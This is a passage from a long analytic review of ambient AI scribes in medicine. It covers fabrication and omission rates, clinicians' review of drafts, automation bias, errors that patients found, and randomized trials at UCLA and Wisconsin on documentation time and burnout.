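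In the Suki study, physicians who had not been at the 97 visits wrote notes from the same recordings the AI scribe used, and blinded specialists reviewed both versions. The specialists found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the AI notes higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80 out of 5) and lower for succinctness (3.72 against 4.40), and they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%.

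The result on fabrications is more credible because it goes against the vendor's interest. But the company left out recordings with very poor audio, and one physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so the comparison may partly reflect the habits of five people. The 20% is surprisingly high for doctors who had the recording. The reviewers probably counted some debatable inferences as fabrications, and if so, the 31% includes some too.

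Other comparisons have had mixed results. The Veterans study gave human notes higher scores than AI notes, including 42.2 points against 34.8 for a chest pain visit where both people wore masks, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. Wolfe and Welsh describe a pilot in one emergency department that compared AI scribes with human scribes over 710 visits. Note quality was similar for adults but lower with AI for children. In the trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes outscored clinicians' usual ones, but 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen fabrications, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned.

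*For the record* concludes that AI omits less than clinicians do but adds more unsupported content. This is plausible, since clinicians writing notes between patients get tired and software does not. An unedited AI draft is probably more likely to contain something invented than a note by an unhurried clinician, and less likely to leave things out than a note written in a hurry. None of these studies shows which kind of note harms patients more.

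Asgari and colleagues report that their best prompts reduced the rate of serious errors to below published rates for human notes. But different reviewers counted the errors in the human notes, and Fox and colleagues' experiment shows how much a change of reviewers can alter the count. Asgari and colleagues also reused consultations from one experiment to the next, so their best prompts may work better on those consultations than on new ones.

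A fair comparison would use real visits that have both an AI draft and a note the clinician wrote at the usual pace without the scribe. Reviewers independent of the vendor would judge both by the same written standard, without knowing which was which, and grade each error by the harm it could do. They would also need to compare signed notes, because clinicians are supposed to correct the scribe's draft before signing it.

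The reviewers would also need more than the recording. If a doctor felt the dent in the coughing patient's shin and wrote "ankles slightly swollen", the note would be right, but a reviewer with only the audio would call it a fabrication. Video or an observer in the room could prevent this mistake.

The comparison would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 20%, researchers would need about 290 notes of each kind. Serious errors are rarer, and detecting a difference between 5% and 3% would take about 1,500 of each. Reviewing both kinds of note from the same visits could reduce these numbers somewhat, but the Suki study, with 97 visits, was far too small to compare serious errors.

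## Checking, correcting and signing the draft

An error in a draft does little harm if the clinician corrects it before signing. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that telling clinicians to review the draft is too vague to get errors corrected. They want hospitals to teach a fixed routine that starts with the riskiest details: drug names and doses, tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and how certain a diagnosis is.

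### What to read first and what to compare it with

The best time to read the draft is straight after the visit, with the patient still in the room if possible. Most scribes finish the draft within a minute or so, so the usual reason for delay is that the next patient is waiting. When Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to check drafts for errors, a quarter of the checks took place more than 21 hours after the visit.

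Before opening the draft, the clinician should decide which few facts it must contain, because nothing in the draft will remind her of a fact it omits. For the woman with the cough, these are the sulfa allergy, the swollen ankles and the switch to losartan. Typing a few words during the visit also helps, because memory fades.

| Check | Typical error | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and doses | A drug with a similar name, or half the dose | The prescription just issued and the medication list |
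| Allergies | "No known drug allergies" after an inaudible answer | The patient and the allergy list |
| Negations | A "no" that disappears, or a denial nobody made | The patient, or the clinician's own jottings |
| Examination findings | Normal findings for something nobody examined | What the clinician actually did |
| Diagnosis and plan | A guess written as a fact, or a rejected treatment written as started | The orders in the EHR and what the clinician told the patient |

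This checking order is based on the audits, in which errors in medicines and allergies were the largest group. Nobody seems to have tested whether it catches more errors than reading from top to bottom.

The table leaves out the transcript because transcripts contain the speech recognizer's mistakes. The transcript is useful for settling what somebody said, but it doesn't help when the answer isn't in it, as with the coughing woman's allergies. If neither the patient nor the older record can provide the answer, the clinician should write that the allergies are unconfirmed.

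Drafts from visits with more than two people also need to be checked for facts about someone other than the patient. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used the scribe Abridge. One draft had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come in to discuss.

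### How clinicians work with drafts

Some of the earliest observations come from Babylon, a company whose clinicians saw UK patients by video. In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) had five GPs hold mock consultations with an actor. As they talked, a note appeared on screen, typed by a second clinician out of sight. At first all five GPs took their own notes and compared them with the on-screen note after the call. With practice, some only glanced at the screen and typed whatever was missing. Others kept quick notes for use during the call and replaced them with the fuller on-screen text at the end.

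The team then tested working software in 307 real consultations over three weeks. Five GPs copied between 13% and 97% of the generated text into their notes, and always edited it before use. In difficult consultations, such as those about mental health or several connected problems, all five went back to writing the note themselves. The GPs' working habits matter more here than the percentages, because the samples were very small and the software was far weaker than today's.

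Clinicians who use current products leave more of the draft unchanged. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed 34.4% of the words in a typical note, and family physicians changed 8.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also reports wide variation, with a small group that accepted drafts almost unchanged and a larger one that apparently restructured them extensively.

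*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low edit rate can mean either that the AI was accurate or that nobody looked closely. A high rate is hard to interpret too, because many edits don't correct errors. The clinicians at Irvine also edited drafts to satisfy insurers, protect themselves legally, add details their specialty expects and make the text sound like a medical note.

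In their content analysis, Guo and colleagues sorted 713 edits from 200 notes by subject, and an edit could have more than one subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. The researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell which edits fixed mistakes. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

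Clinicians often edit a draft to make it less certain, changing "due to" to "likely due to" or a stated diagnosis to a suspected one. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), replacement edits added such qualifiers more often than they removed them. Some of this is legal caution, but several of the Irvine clinicians complained that the scribe had turned a possibility they mentioned aloud into a firm diagnosis.

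### Why reviewers miss fluent errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

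Checking a note may be easier than checking a radiology rating, because a doctor may remember the right drug when the draft has the wrong one, whereas a radiologist has to make a difficult judgment to overrule a wrong rating. Still, ten correct answers were enough to build trust in the experiment. Fluent, confident text may make the bias worse, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

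Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomized trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The group given suggestions with serious errors planted in them had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

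Accurate scribes may also make clinicians less careful. According to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), users are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Fatigue probably adds to the temptation, because many clinicians finish their notes in the evening.

Doctors also forget details over the day and may rely on the draft to supply them. By mid-afternoon, a doctor may have seen ten more patients and forgotten whether the woman with the cough mentioned an allergy. "No known drug allergies" in the draft then looks right because most notes contain it.

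### How many flawed notes get signed

Researchers do not seem to have planted errors in AI scribes' drafts and counted how many clinicians catch, although hospitals need that figure. The closest experiment used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

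Clinicians reviewing a scribe's draft might do better because they took part in the conversation, or worse because a note is usually longer than a reply and they have many to review. More encouragingly, *For the record* reports that in notes dictated or transcribed with speech recognition, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The calculation below uses a catch rate of 80%, which is an assumption. A clinician signs 20 notes a day, and a quarter of the drafts are flawed, close to the 24.8% in Fox and colleagues' audit:

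20 notes × 0.25 = 5 flawed drafts

5 flawed drafts × (1 − 0.80) = 1 flawed note signed per day

| Flawed drafts corrected | Source of the figure | Flawed notes signed per day | Per year of 220 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Replies to patients' messages | 3.3 | About 730 |
| 80% | Assumption | 1.0 | 220 |
| 88% | Notes from speech recognition | 0.6 | About 135 |

Most of these errors would not hurt anyone. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that posed a serious risk, or about one draft a day for this clinician. If she caught 80% of these, she would still sign a note with a serious error about once a week. The calculation assumes that all flawed drafts are equally easy to catch, but a misspelled name is much easier to notice than a missing symptom.

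### When checking takes longer than typing

A scribe saves a clinician time on a note only if

minutes to write the note without the scribe > minutes to check and correct the draft

*For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulation. The Wisconsin physicians described earlier spent about 8.4 minutes per visit on notes, so at that editing speed each would save 3.9 minutes per visit, or almost an hour over 15 visits. A doctor who types a short note in four minutes would lose half a minute on each note.

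The margin may be narrower in the UK, where consultations typically last ten minutes. NHS England estimates that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). If that estimate already includes a quick check, a more careful one would reduce the time saved.

Suppose the clinician with 20 notes a day spends an extra minute checking each one, and this raises her catch rate from 80% to 90% (again an assumption). With 40 minutes of extra checking over two days, she would sign one fewer flawed note. Preventing one serious error would take about three hours. That may well be worthwhile to prevent a wrong dose, but she would do better to spend the extra minute on medicines, allergies and the plan than on rereading the whole note more slowly.

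### What happens to an error after signing

Suppose the doctor signs the bad draft for the woman with the cough, and it wrongly lists asthma (her sister's) and no known drug allergies. At the next visit, a colleague copies the history into a new note, and later a referral letter to a urologist repeats it. The urologist prescribes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that contains a sulfa drug, and if someone has updated the allergy list from the note, the EHR gives no warning. A billing clerk adds a code for asthma to the insurance claim, and a registry counts her as an asthma patient without an inhaler. Correcting the first note would not correct any of these other records.

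Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors through later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, and check whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. The article has no data of its own. Clinicians already spread errors by copying old text, and an AI scribe gives them another source of errors to copy.

In a test of 20 LLMs, medical misinformation misled the models more easily when it appeared in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). An LLM that summarizes a patient's chart may therefore repeat a scribe's error as fact.

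### The errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, looked into AI scribes after patients complained to its local branches about mistakes in their records. For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), it commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 stories from people who chose to answer a separate survey. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four errors:

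- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

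A clinician who checked negations against the original test result would have caught the demyelination error.

Patients often found errors by reading their own letters and summaries. One, who was also a health professional, reported a misdiagnosis, which the service eventually corrected but called a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, checked the notes in the NHS App and found that they matched neither the patient's memory nor what the patient had meant to say. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a case from outside the Healthwatch collection, in which a patient found a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use in a medical letter.

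These cases show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often. People with a complaint are more likely to send in a story, while patients who never read their notes can't report errors in them. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate, and one contributor found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. A previous survey that was not about AI found that one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*.

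In the UK survey *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 55% of GPs who used a scribe rated its notes better than standard ones, but 32% saw errors often or always. They reported errors most often in consultations that involved several people, a complex history or a language other than English, so those drafts are worth checking most carefully.

### Aids for the reviewer

Linking each sentence to the recording lets clinicians quickly check a sentence they doubt, but it doesn't help them notice errors they don't suspect. Showing the whole transcript live is probably a mistake. Knoll and colleagues showed mock-ups of this to five GPs, and all five found it too distracting. The GPs preferred a draft that grew on screen during the consultation, so that they could correct it while the patient was there.

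**Automatic checkers.** The LLM-based checkers that Fox and colleagues tested failed to flag most notes that had an omission. A newer program lists likely omissions for a clinician to accept or reject. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. A reviewer would read ten suggestions to find about three to six worth acting on, which is reasonable for a hospital stay but a lot for a ten-minute visit.

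It's also unclear whether such lists make clinicians better reviewers. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians checked AI summaries with and without automatic flags. Their detection rate for omissions was 9.9 percentage points higher with the flags, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their edits cut the omission rate by about 12 points either way. Three clinicians are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that clinicians will correct the errors a checker flags. Clinicians who trust a checker might also read less carefully.

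**Reading the plan aloud.** Two of the GPs in the mock consultations read the generated note back to the patient near the end of the call. This check takes the least effort, and it may be the best one for medicines and allergies, because the patient is the one person present who knows what she takes and what she has reacted to. Doing it before the recording stops also means the facts are recorded a second time. Clinicians at Irvine noticed that a draft could keep an early version of the patient's story unless somebody restated the later one. Saying "So, you're allergic to sulfa, we're stopping lisinopril, and you'll take losartan once a day" takes a few seconds. Reading the plan aloud can't catch errors that the scribe makes afterwards, and no trial seems to have measured how many errors it prevents.

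Sending the note to the patient catches errors that only the patient would recognize, such as the Prozac instruction. Patients are less likely to notice a wrong test result or a missing examination finding, and many won't read the note, so their review serves as a backup after the clinician's check. In Healthwatch England's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's text.

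### What clinicians lose when they stop writing

Writing a note can be part of deciding what is wrong with the patient. A doctor putting the assessment into words may notice that the ankle swelling doesn't fit the diagnosis, or that she forgot to ask about breathlessness. Hassey and Gooch (2026), both GPs, make this argument in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, and Gooch has stopped using his own scribe. They accept NHS England's figures on time saved but doubt that the saving is worth losing those moments of thought.

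Clinicians disagree about whether writing notes helps them think. Of the seven whom Knoll and colleagues interviewed, two said that taking notes helped them organize their thoughts and arrive at a plan. The other five saw it as record-keeping that took time from patients. A review of 27 articles, summarized in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, partly supports the first view. It warns that AI scribes could weaken clinicians' recall and reduce their practice in reasoning, and cites clinicians who did not recognize their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. These reports don't establish that AI scribes caused the forgetting, since clinicians also forget patients whose notes they typed themselves.

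The main reply is that a doctor who isn't typing can listen. In Knoll and colleagues' live test, five GPs rated how easy it was to focus on the patient and to finish the note in time. Their average rating for focus rose from 6.2 to 8.3 out of 10, but their rating for finishing the note rose only from 4.8 to 5.5. NHS England's evaluation, which Hassey and Gooch cite, found 23.5% more time in direct interaction with patients. A doctor who uses that time to ask a better question may reason better than she would have while typing. Neither result measures reasoning, though, and the first relies on a few people rating their own experience.

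The worry is more serious for trainees. An experienced GP who stops writing notes has already learned to build an assessment, but medical students and junior doctors learn partly by writing assessments and having a senior correct them. Trainees may also be the worst placed to check an AI draft, as the least experienced radiologists were when the suggestions were wrong. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried AI ward-round notes in a simulation liked the detail but expected to have to review everything, even though they are still learning to write such notes themselves.

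Clinicians could let the scribe draft part of the note and write the rest themselves. Babylon's software drafted only the history and examination, because Knoll and colleagues feared that generated diagnoses or treatment advice would influence the GPs' decisions. A teaching hospital could do the same for trainees, who would write the assessment and plan themselves before seeing any draft of it. This would save less time, but trainees would still practise their reasoning and would have an independent version to check the scribe's against.

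## Testing the tools in randomized trials

Hospitals usually run a pilot to find out whether checking a scribe's drafts is less work than writing notes. They give the scribe to some clinicians and compare note time and burnout before and after. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 scribe studies published between 2023 and 2026. Most were small pilots or observational studies, and only four were randomized trials.

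Pilots can mislead because of who takes part. For *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, Sutter Health, a Californian hospital and clinic network, picked 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders and informatics enthusiasts. Such people probably learn a new tool quickly and want it to succeed. Comparing users with colleagues who declined the scribe doesn't solve the problem, because those colleagues may already type fast, see many patients through interpreters or distrust the software. Their note times would then differ from the users' even if nobody had a scribe.

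Workloads also change over time, with flu seasons, holidays, new billing rules and EHR updates. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians who had no scribe cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in two months. Physicians who got the scribe Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Without a control group, the whole 41-second drop would have looked like Nabla's effect, but about 18 seconds of it would probably have happened anyway.

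In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the scribe. The groups then differ only by chance in typing speed, enthusiasm and patients, and they work through the same flu season. Researchers normally compare everyone in the groups they were assigned to, including people who hardly used the scribe, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping the people who gave up would bring back the problem with volunteers, because those who keep using a scribe are the ones it suits.

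### Putting a number on burnout

EHR logs can supply time in note, but researchers have to ask clinicians about burnout and workload. The trials used three questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z 2.0 | Burnout, stress and the working environment | 10 to 50 | Higher |
| Physician Task Load | How demanding the work feels, in four questions | 0 to 400 | Lower |
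| Professional Fulfillment Index, burnout part | Exhaustion from work and disengagement from other people, in ten questions | 0 to 4 | Lower |
| Professional Fulfillment Index, fulfillment part | Reward and meaning found in work, in six questions | 0 to 4 | Higher |

*Workforce nurturing*, an Australian study of doctors' wellbeing, explains that each score on Stanford's Professional Fulfillment Index is the average of the answers. Some researchers number the answers 0 to 4 and others 1 to 5. A difference between two groups is the same on either scale, but a percentage change is smaller on the second because the starting score is one point higher.

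Researchers have not agreed on how many points count as a meaningful change on these scales. A common rule of thumb uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being*, a randomized trial in Massachusetts, used 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations as the smallest change that matters. On the burnout part of the Stanford index, where the standard deviation was about 0.7 points in one trial, that is 0.2 to 0.35 points. A physician's score would change by that much if she moved two to four of her ten answers one step, for example from "moderately" to "a little".

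### Two products against usual care at UCLA

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, compared DAX Copilot and Nabla with usual care. They recruited 313 outpatient physicians through leaders' referrals and department-wide emails, and 238 of them, from 14 specialties, qualified. They randomly assigned these physicians to DAX, Nabla or no scribe, keeping the three groups similar in note time, burnout and clinic days per week. The trial ran from November 4, 2024, to January 3, 2025, and covered about 72,000 visits.

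The main outcome was the change in the logarithm of time in note. Researchers often use logarithms for times so that a few very long ones don't dominate the average and so that the results can be converted to percentages. The table compares each group's change with the control group's and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time in note | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
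| Mini-Z 2.0 | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Physician Task Load | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (Stanford index) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla significantly reduced note time, and the reduction was small. Time per note fell by 23 seconds more in the Nabla group than in the control group, or about six minutes over a day of 15 visits. The evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX is weaker still. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found Nabla 7.8% faster than DAX, with an interval from 15.5% to 0.1%. A few more slow notes in the Nabla group could have erased that difference.

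Wellbeing scores improved by similar amounts with both products, even though DAX saved almost no time. Mass General Brigham researchers also found that modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout (*AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*).

These improvements are modest. The gain on the Mini-Z equals fewer than three of its ten answers moving up one step. UCLA Health describes it as an improvement of about 7% in burnout scores, which matches 2.8 points on a 40-point range, but the Mini-Z also covers working conditions. If exhaustion scores at UCLA varied as much as the burnout scores in the Wisconsin trial described below, the drops of 0.23 and 0.32 points would be about a third and just under half of a standard deviation, within the range that the coaching trial treated as the smallest difference that matters. Two of the six wellbeing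 intervals include zero. The preprint concluded that scribes "led to modest improvements," but the published paper more fairly describes the improvements as potential and calls for larger trials to confirm them.

Physicians also rated how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally." Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

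The single reported event is not very reassuring. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 of the trial's visits. If 5.3% of the drafts had contained an error that posed a serious risk, as in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, there would have been about 800 such drafts. Physicians may have corrected nearly all of them, the errors they missed may have been harmless, or those errors may have caused harm that nobody connected with the note. A trial that relies on physicians to report events can't distinguish between these explanations.

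### From all visits to scribed visits

Physicians in the trial used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Fewer than 10% of patients declined, so in most of the remaining visits the physician must have chosen not to use it or been unable to. The 9.5% reduction therefore averages the visits with Nabla and the much larger number without it:

average saving = (share of visits with the scribe × saving in those visits) + (share without × saving in those)

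If Nabla had no effect on the visits where nobody used it, the second part is zero:

9.5% = 0.295 × saving per scribed visit

saving per scribed visit = 9.5% / 0.295 = 32%

A one-third reduction in time per note, about 78 seconds, is much more attractive. But the estimate is also more uncertain, with a confidence interval from 6% to 58%. The same calculation for DAX gives a 5% reduction, with an interval from 28% faster to 18% slower.

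The 32% figure also depends on the assumption that using the scribe for some visits didn't change how long physicians took to write notes for the others. Physicians might write those notes faster because they have a smaller backlog, or more slowly because they are out of practice at typing. The saving per scribed visit would be 27% if the unscribed notes became 2% faster and 37% if they became 2% slower.

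Physicians also chose which visits to record. If they picked those with the longest notes, the scribed visits would normally account for more than 29.5% of note time, and the saving per scribed visit would be smaller. If they accounted for 40%, for example, the saving would be 24%. A scribe may save no time on visits with interpreters or several speakers, so it may be sensible for physicians not to record them. A hospital that told its physicians to record every visit should therefore not expect to save 32%.

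### Wisconsin's staggered start

The other main trial tested the scribe Abridge at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, by Afshar and Baumann, describes 66 participants, of whom 48 were physicians and 18 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They had to be willing to use the scribe, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple device, the only kind the software ran on. Twelve had already been using scribes, so for some of them the software may have replaced a person instead of typing.

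The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every participant eventually gets the tool, starting at a randomly assigned time. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the team chose this design because giving the scribe to all participants at once was impractical. Participants started in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026).

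| Group | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (22 people) | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Second (21 people) | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Third (23 people) | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe |

Suppose a bad flu season in weeks 7 to 12 raises everyone's burnout score by 0.2 points, and the scribe lowers it by 0.4. The second group's score then falls by only 0.2 when its members get the scribe. The third group, still without the scribe, rises by 0.2 because of the season alone. Subtracting the third group's change from the second group's (−0.2 − 0.2) gives the scribe's effect, −0.4. The trial's statistical model made many such comparisons at once, and also compared each participant's scores before and after getting the scribe.

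Comparing people with themselves mattered in this trial because the groups were small and chance had not balanced them well. The third group started with an average burnout score of 2.74 on the 1-to-5 version of the scale, against 2.36 and 2.33 for the others. The design is weaker in its second half because everyone had the scribe from week 13, which left no comparison group. The effects lasted to the end of the trial, but for the last 12 weeks that finding depends on the statistical model having separated the scribe's effect from other changes at the clinics.

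The trial had two main outcomes, professional fulfillment and burnout. Researchers conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (P < 0.05). If the tool had no effect and the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass this test is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The team therefore split the 5% between the outcomes and required P < 0.025 for each.

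Wolfe and Welsh report that the burnout score fell by 0.44 points (P < 0.001), equivalent to moving four or five of the ten answers by one step. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a change of 0.44 standard deviations. Their slides give the standard deviation of all 66 burnout scores as 0.96, but the figures for the three groups (0.80, 0.65 and 0.56) imply about 0.69, so the digits were probably swapped. The effect is 0.64 standard deviations if the correct figure is 0.69 and 0.46 if it is 0.96, and either would be a meaningful improvement.

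Fulfillment rose by 0.14 points (P = 0.04), which would have been significant in a trial with one main outcome but missed this trial's stricter threshold. The increase was also small, about 0.19 standard deviations, or less than raising one of the six answers by one step would add.

Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the burnout result as a 20% reduction. That figure may come from the share of participants with high exhaustion, which fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, a drop of 20.7 percentage points and a relative drop of 37%. The average score fell by 18% from 2.49, and would have fallen by 30% if the researchers had numbered the answers from 0 instead of 1. A buyer who sees a percentage for burnout should ask for the change in points and the scale used.

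### Minutes saved in Wisconsin

Time in notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 21 minutes) per day, and after-hours work fell by about half an hour. The researchers scaled the logged times to an eight-hour day, which can produce absurd values. For example, a practitioner who sees patients for one hour and then works in the EHR for an hour that evening would be recorded as having eight hours of after-hours work.

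Afshar and Baumann therefore repeated the analysis without the most extreme values. Removing the top 0.5% hardly changed the time saved on notes, which was 0.34 hours with an interval from 0.25 to 0.43. Removing the top 3% cut the saving in after-hours work to 0.19 hours, or 11 minutes, with an interval from zero to 23 minutes, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a hospital should not promise its staff a half-hour saving that depends on 3% of the data.

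The savings in the two trials look more alike after allowing for how often clinicians used the scribes. Median utilization in Wisconsin was 71%, weighted by the number of notes, more than twice the UCLA figures. Primary care physicians at one Wisconsin health system spent 127.5 minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours in 2022–23, as shown earlier. The Wisconsin trial's saving of 0.34 hours is 16% of that time on average, or about 23% per scribed note. The 23% lies between the 5% for DAX and the 32% for Nabla, and well within the uncertainty around Nabla's figure. The comparison is rough because the 127.5 minutes come from a different group of people.

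### Note quality and billing codes

The Wisconsin team also had an LLM score 7,966 of the scribe's notes on the PDSQI-9, the form for LLM-written text. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness, 3.97 for synthesis and 4.99 for comprehensibility. Stigmatizing language appeared in 12 notes. The high thoroughness score is weak evidence that little was missing, because LLM judges tend to overlook omissions. The team did not report these scores for notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

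The billing code comparison did include human notes. ICD-10 is the standard list of diagnosis codes that US clinicians put on insurance claims, and insurers can challenge a claim if the note doesn't support its codes. In a sample of 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, the scribe's notes averaged 6.87 out of 10 for agreement with the final billing diagnosis, and human notes averaged 5.94. The intervals around these averages were narrow and did not overlap.

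This result is less certain than the one for burnout because visits were not randomly assigned to have a scribe-written note. The team balanced the sample by practitioner and type of note, but practitioners could still have used the scribe for visits that were easier to code. The score also measures whether the note supports the code, which a fabricated sentence could do as well as a true one.

Small changes at the hospital can affect coding more than the scribe does. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to the note template during preparations for the trial cut the accuracy of ICD-10 documentation from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. If the trial had started in those weeks, researchers might have attributed the drop to the scribe.

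### Studies since 2025

The two trials still provide the best evidence. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review published in August 2026, pooled research on AI and mental workload. It found 13 studies of ambient scribes and rated these two trials the highest in quality. It also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting. The interval for burnout included zero, so a hospital that buys a scribe could see no reduction in burnout even if the average effect is real. Scribes reduced documentation time by an estimated 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

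Wolfe and Welsh list a later trial, a 2026 study by Webb and colleagues, that compared DAX and Abridge in an academic emergency department. Of the 20 clinicians who enrolled, 18 completed phases with both products. This crossover design needs fewer people because clinicians serve as their own comparison, but 18 people in one department are still too few to rank the two products.

UCLA has also completed a study of how scribes affect patients' experience, but its registration, UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), gives no results. The Wisconsin team interviewed 20 patients, who described clinicians as more attentive and notes as easier to read. The team had invited 856 people, so the 20 may well have been those most interested in the subject.

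### A tool that saved one second

Participants in both trials could see whether they were getting draft notes, so they knew which group they were in. Those who expected the scribe to help may have rated their exhaustion lower as a result. Those without a scribe may have rated their work as worse because they had hoped for one, as the Wisconsin groups waiting their turn probably had.

A trial of a different AI tool gives some idea of how large this effect could be. In early 2026 the UCLA researchers randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to spend 90 days either using Epic's AI chart summarizer, which condenses a patient's existing record, or working as usual. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports the results, which the table compares with the pooled results for both scribes in the earlier UCLA trial.

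| Change against usual care | AI scribes | Chart summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician Task Load (0 to 400) | −35.8 | −27.4 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.27 | −0.24 |
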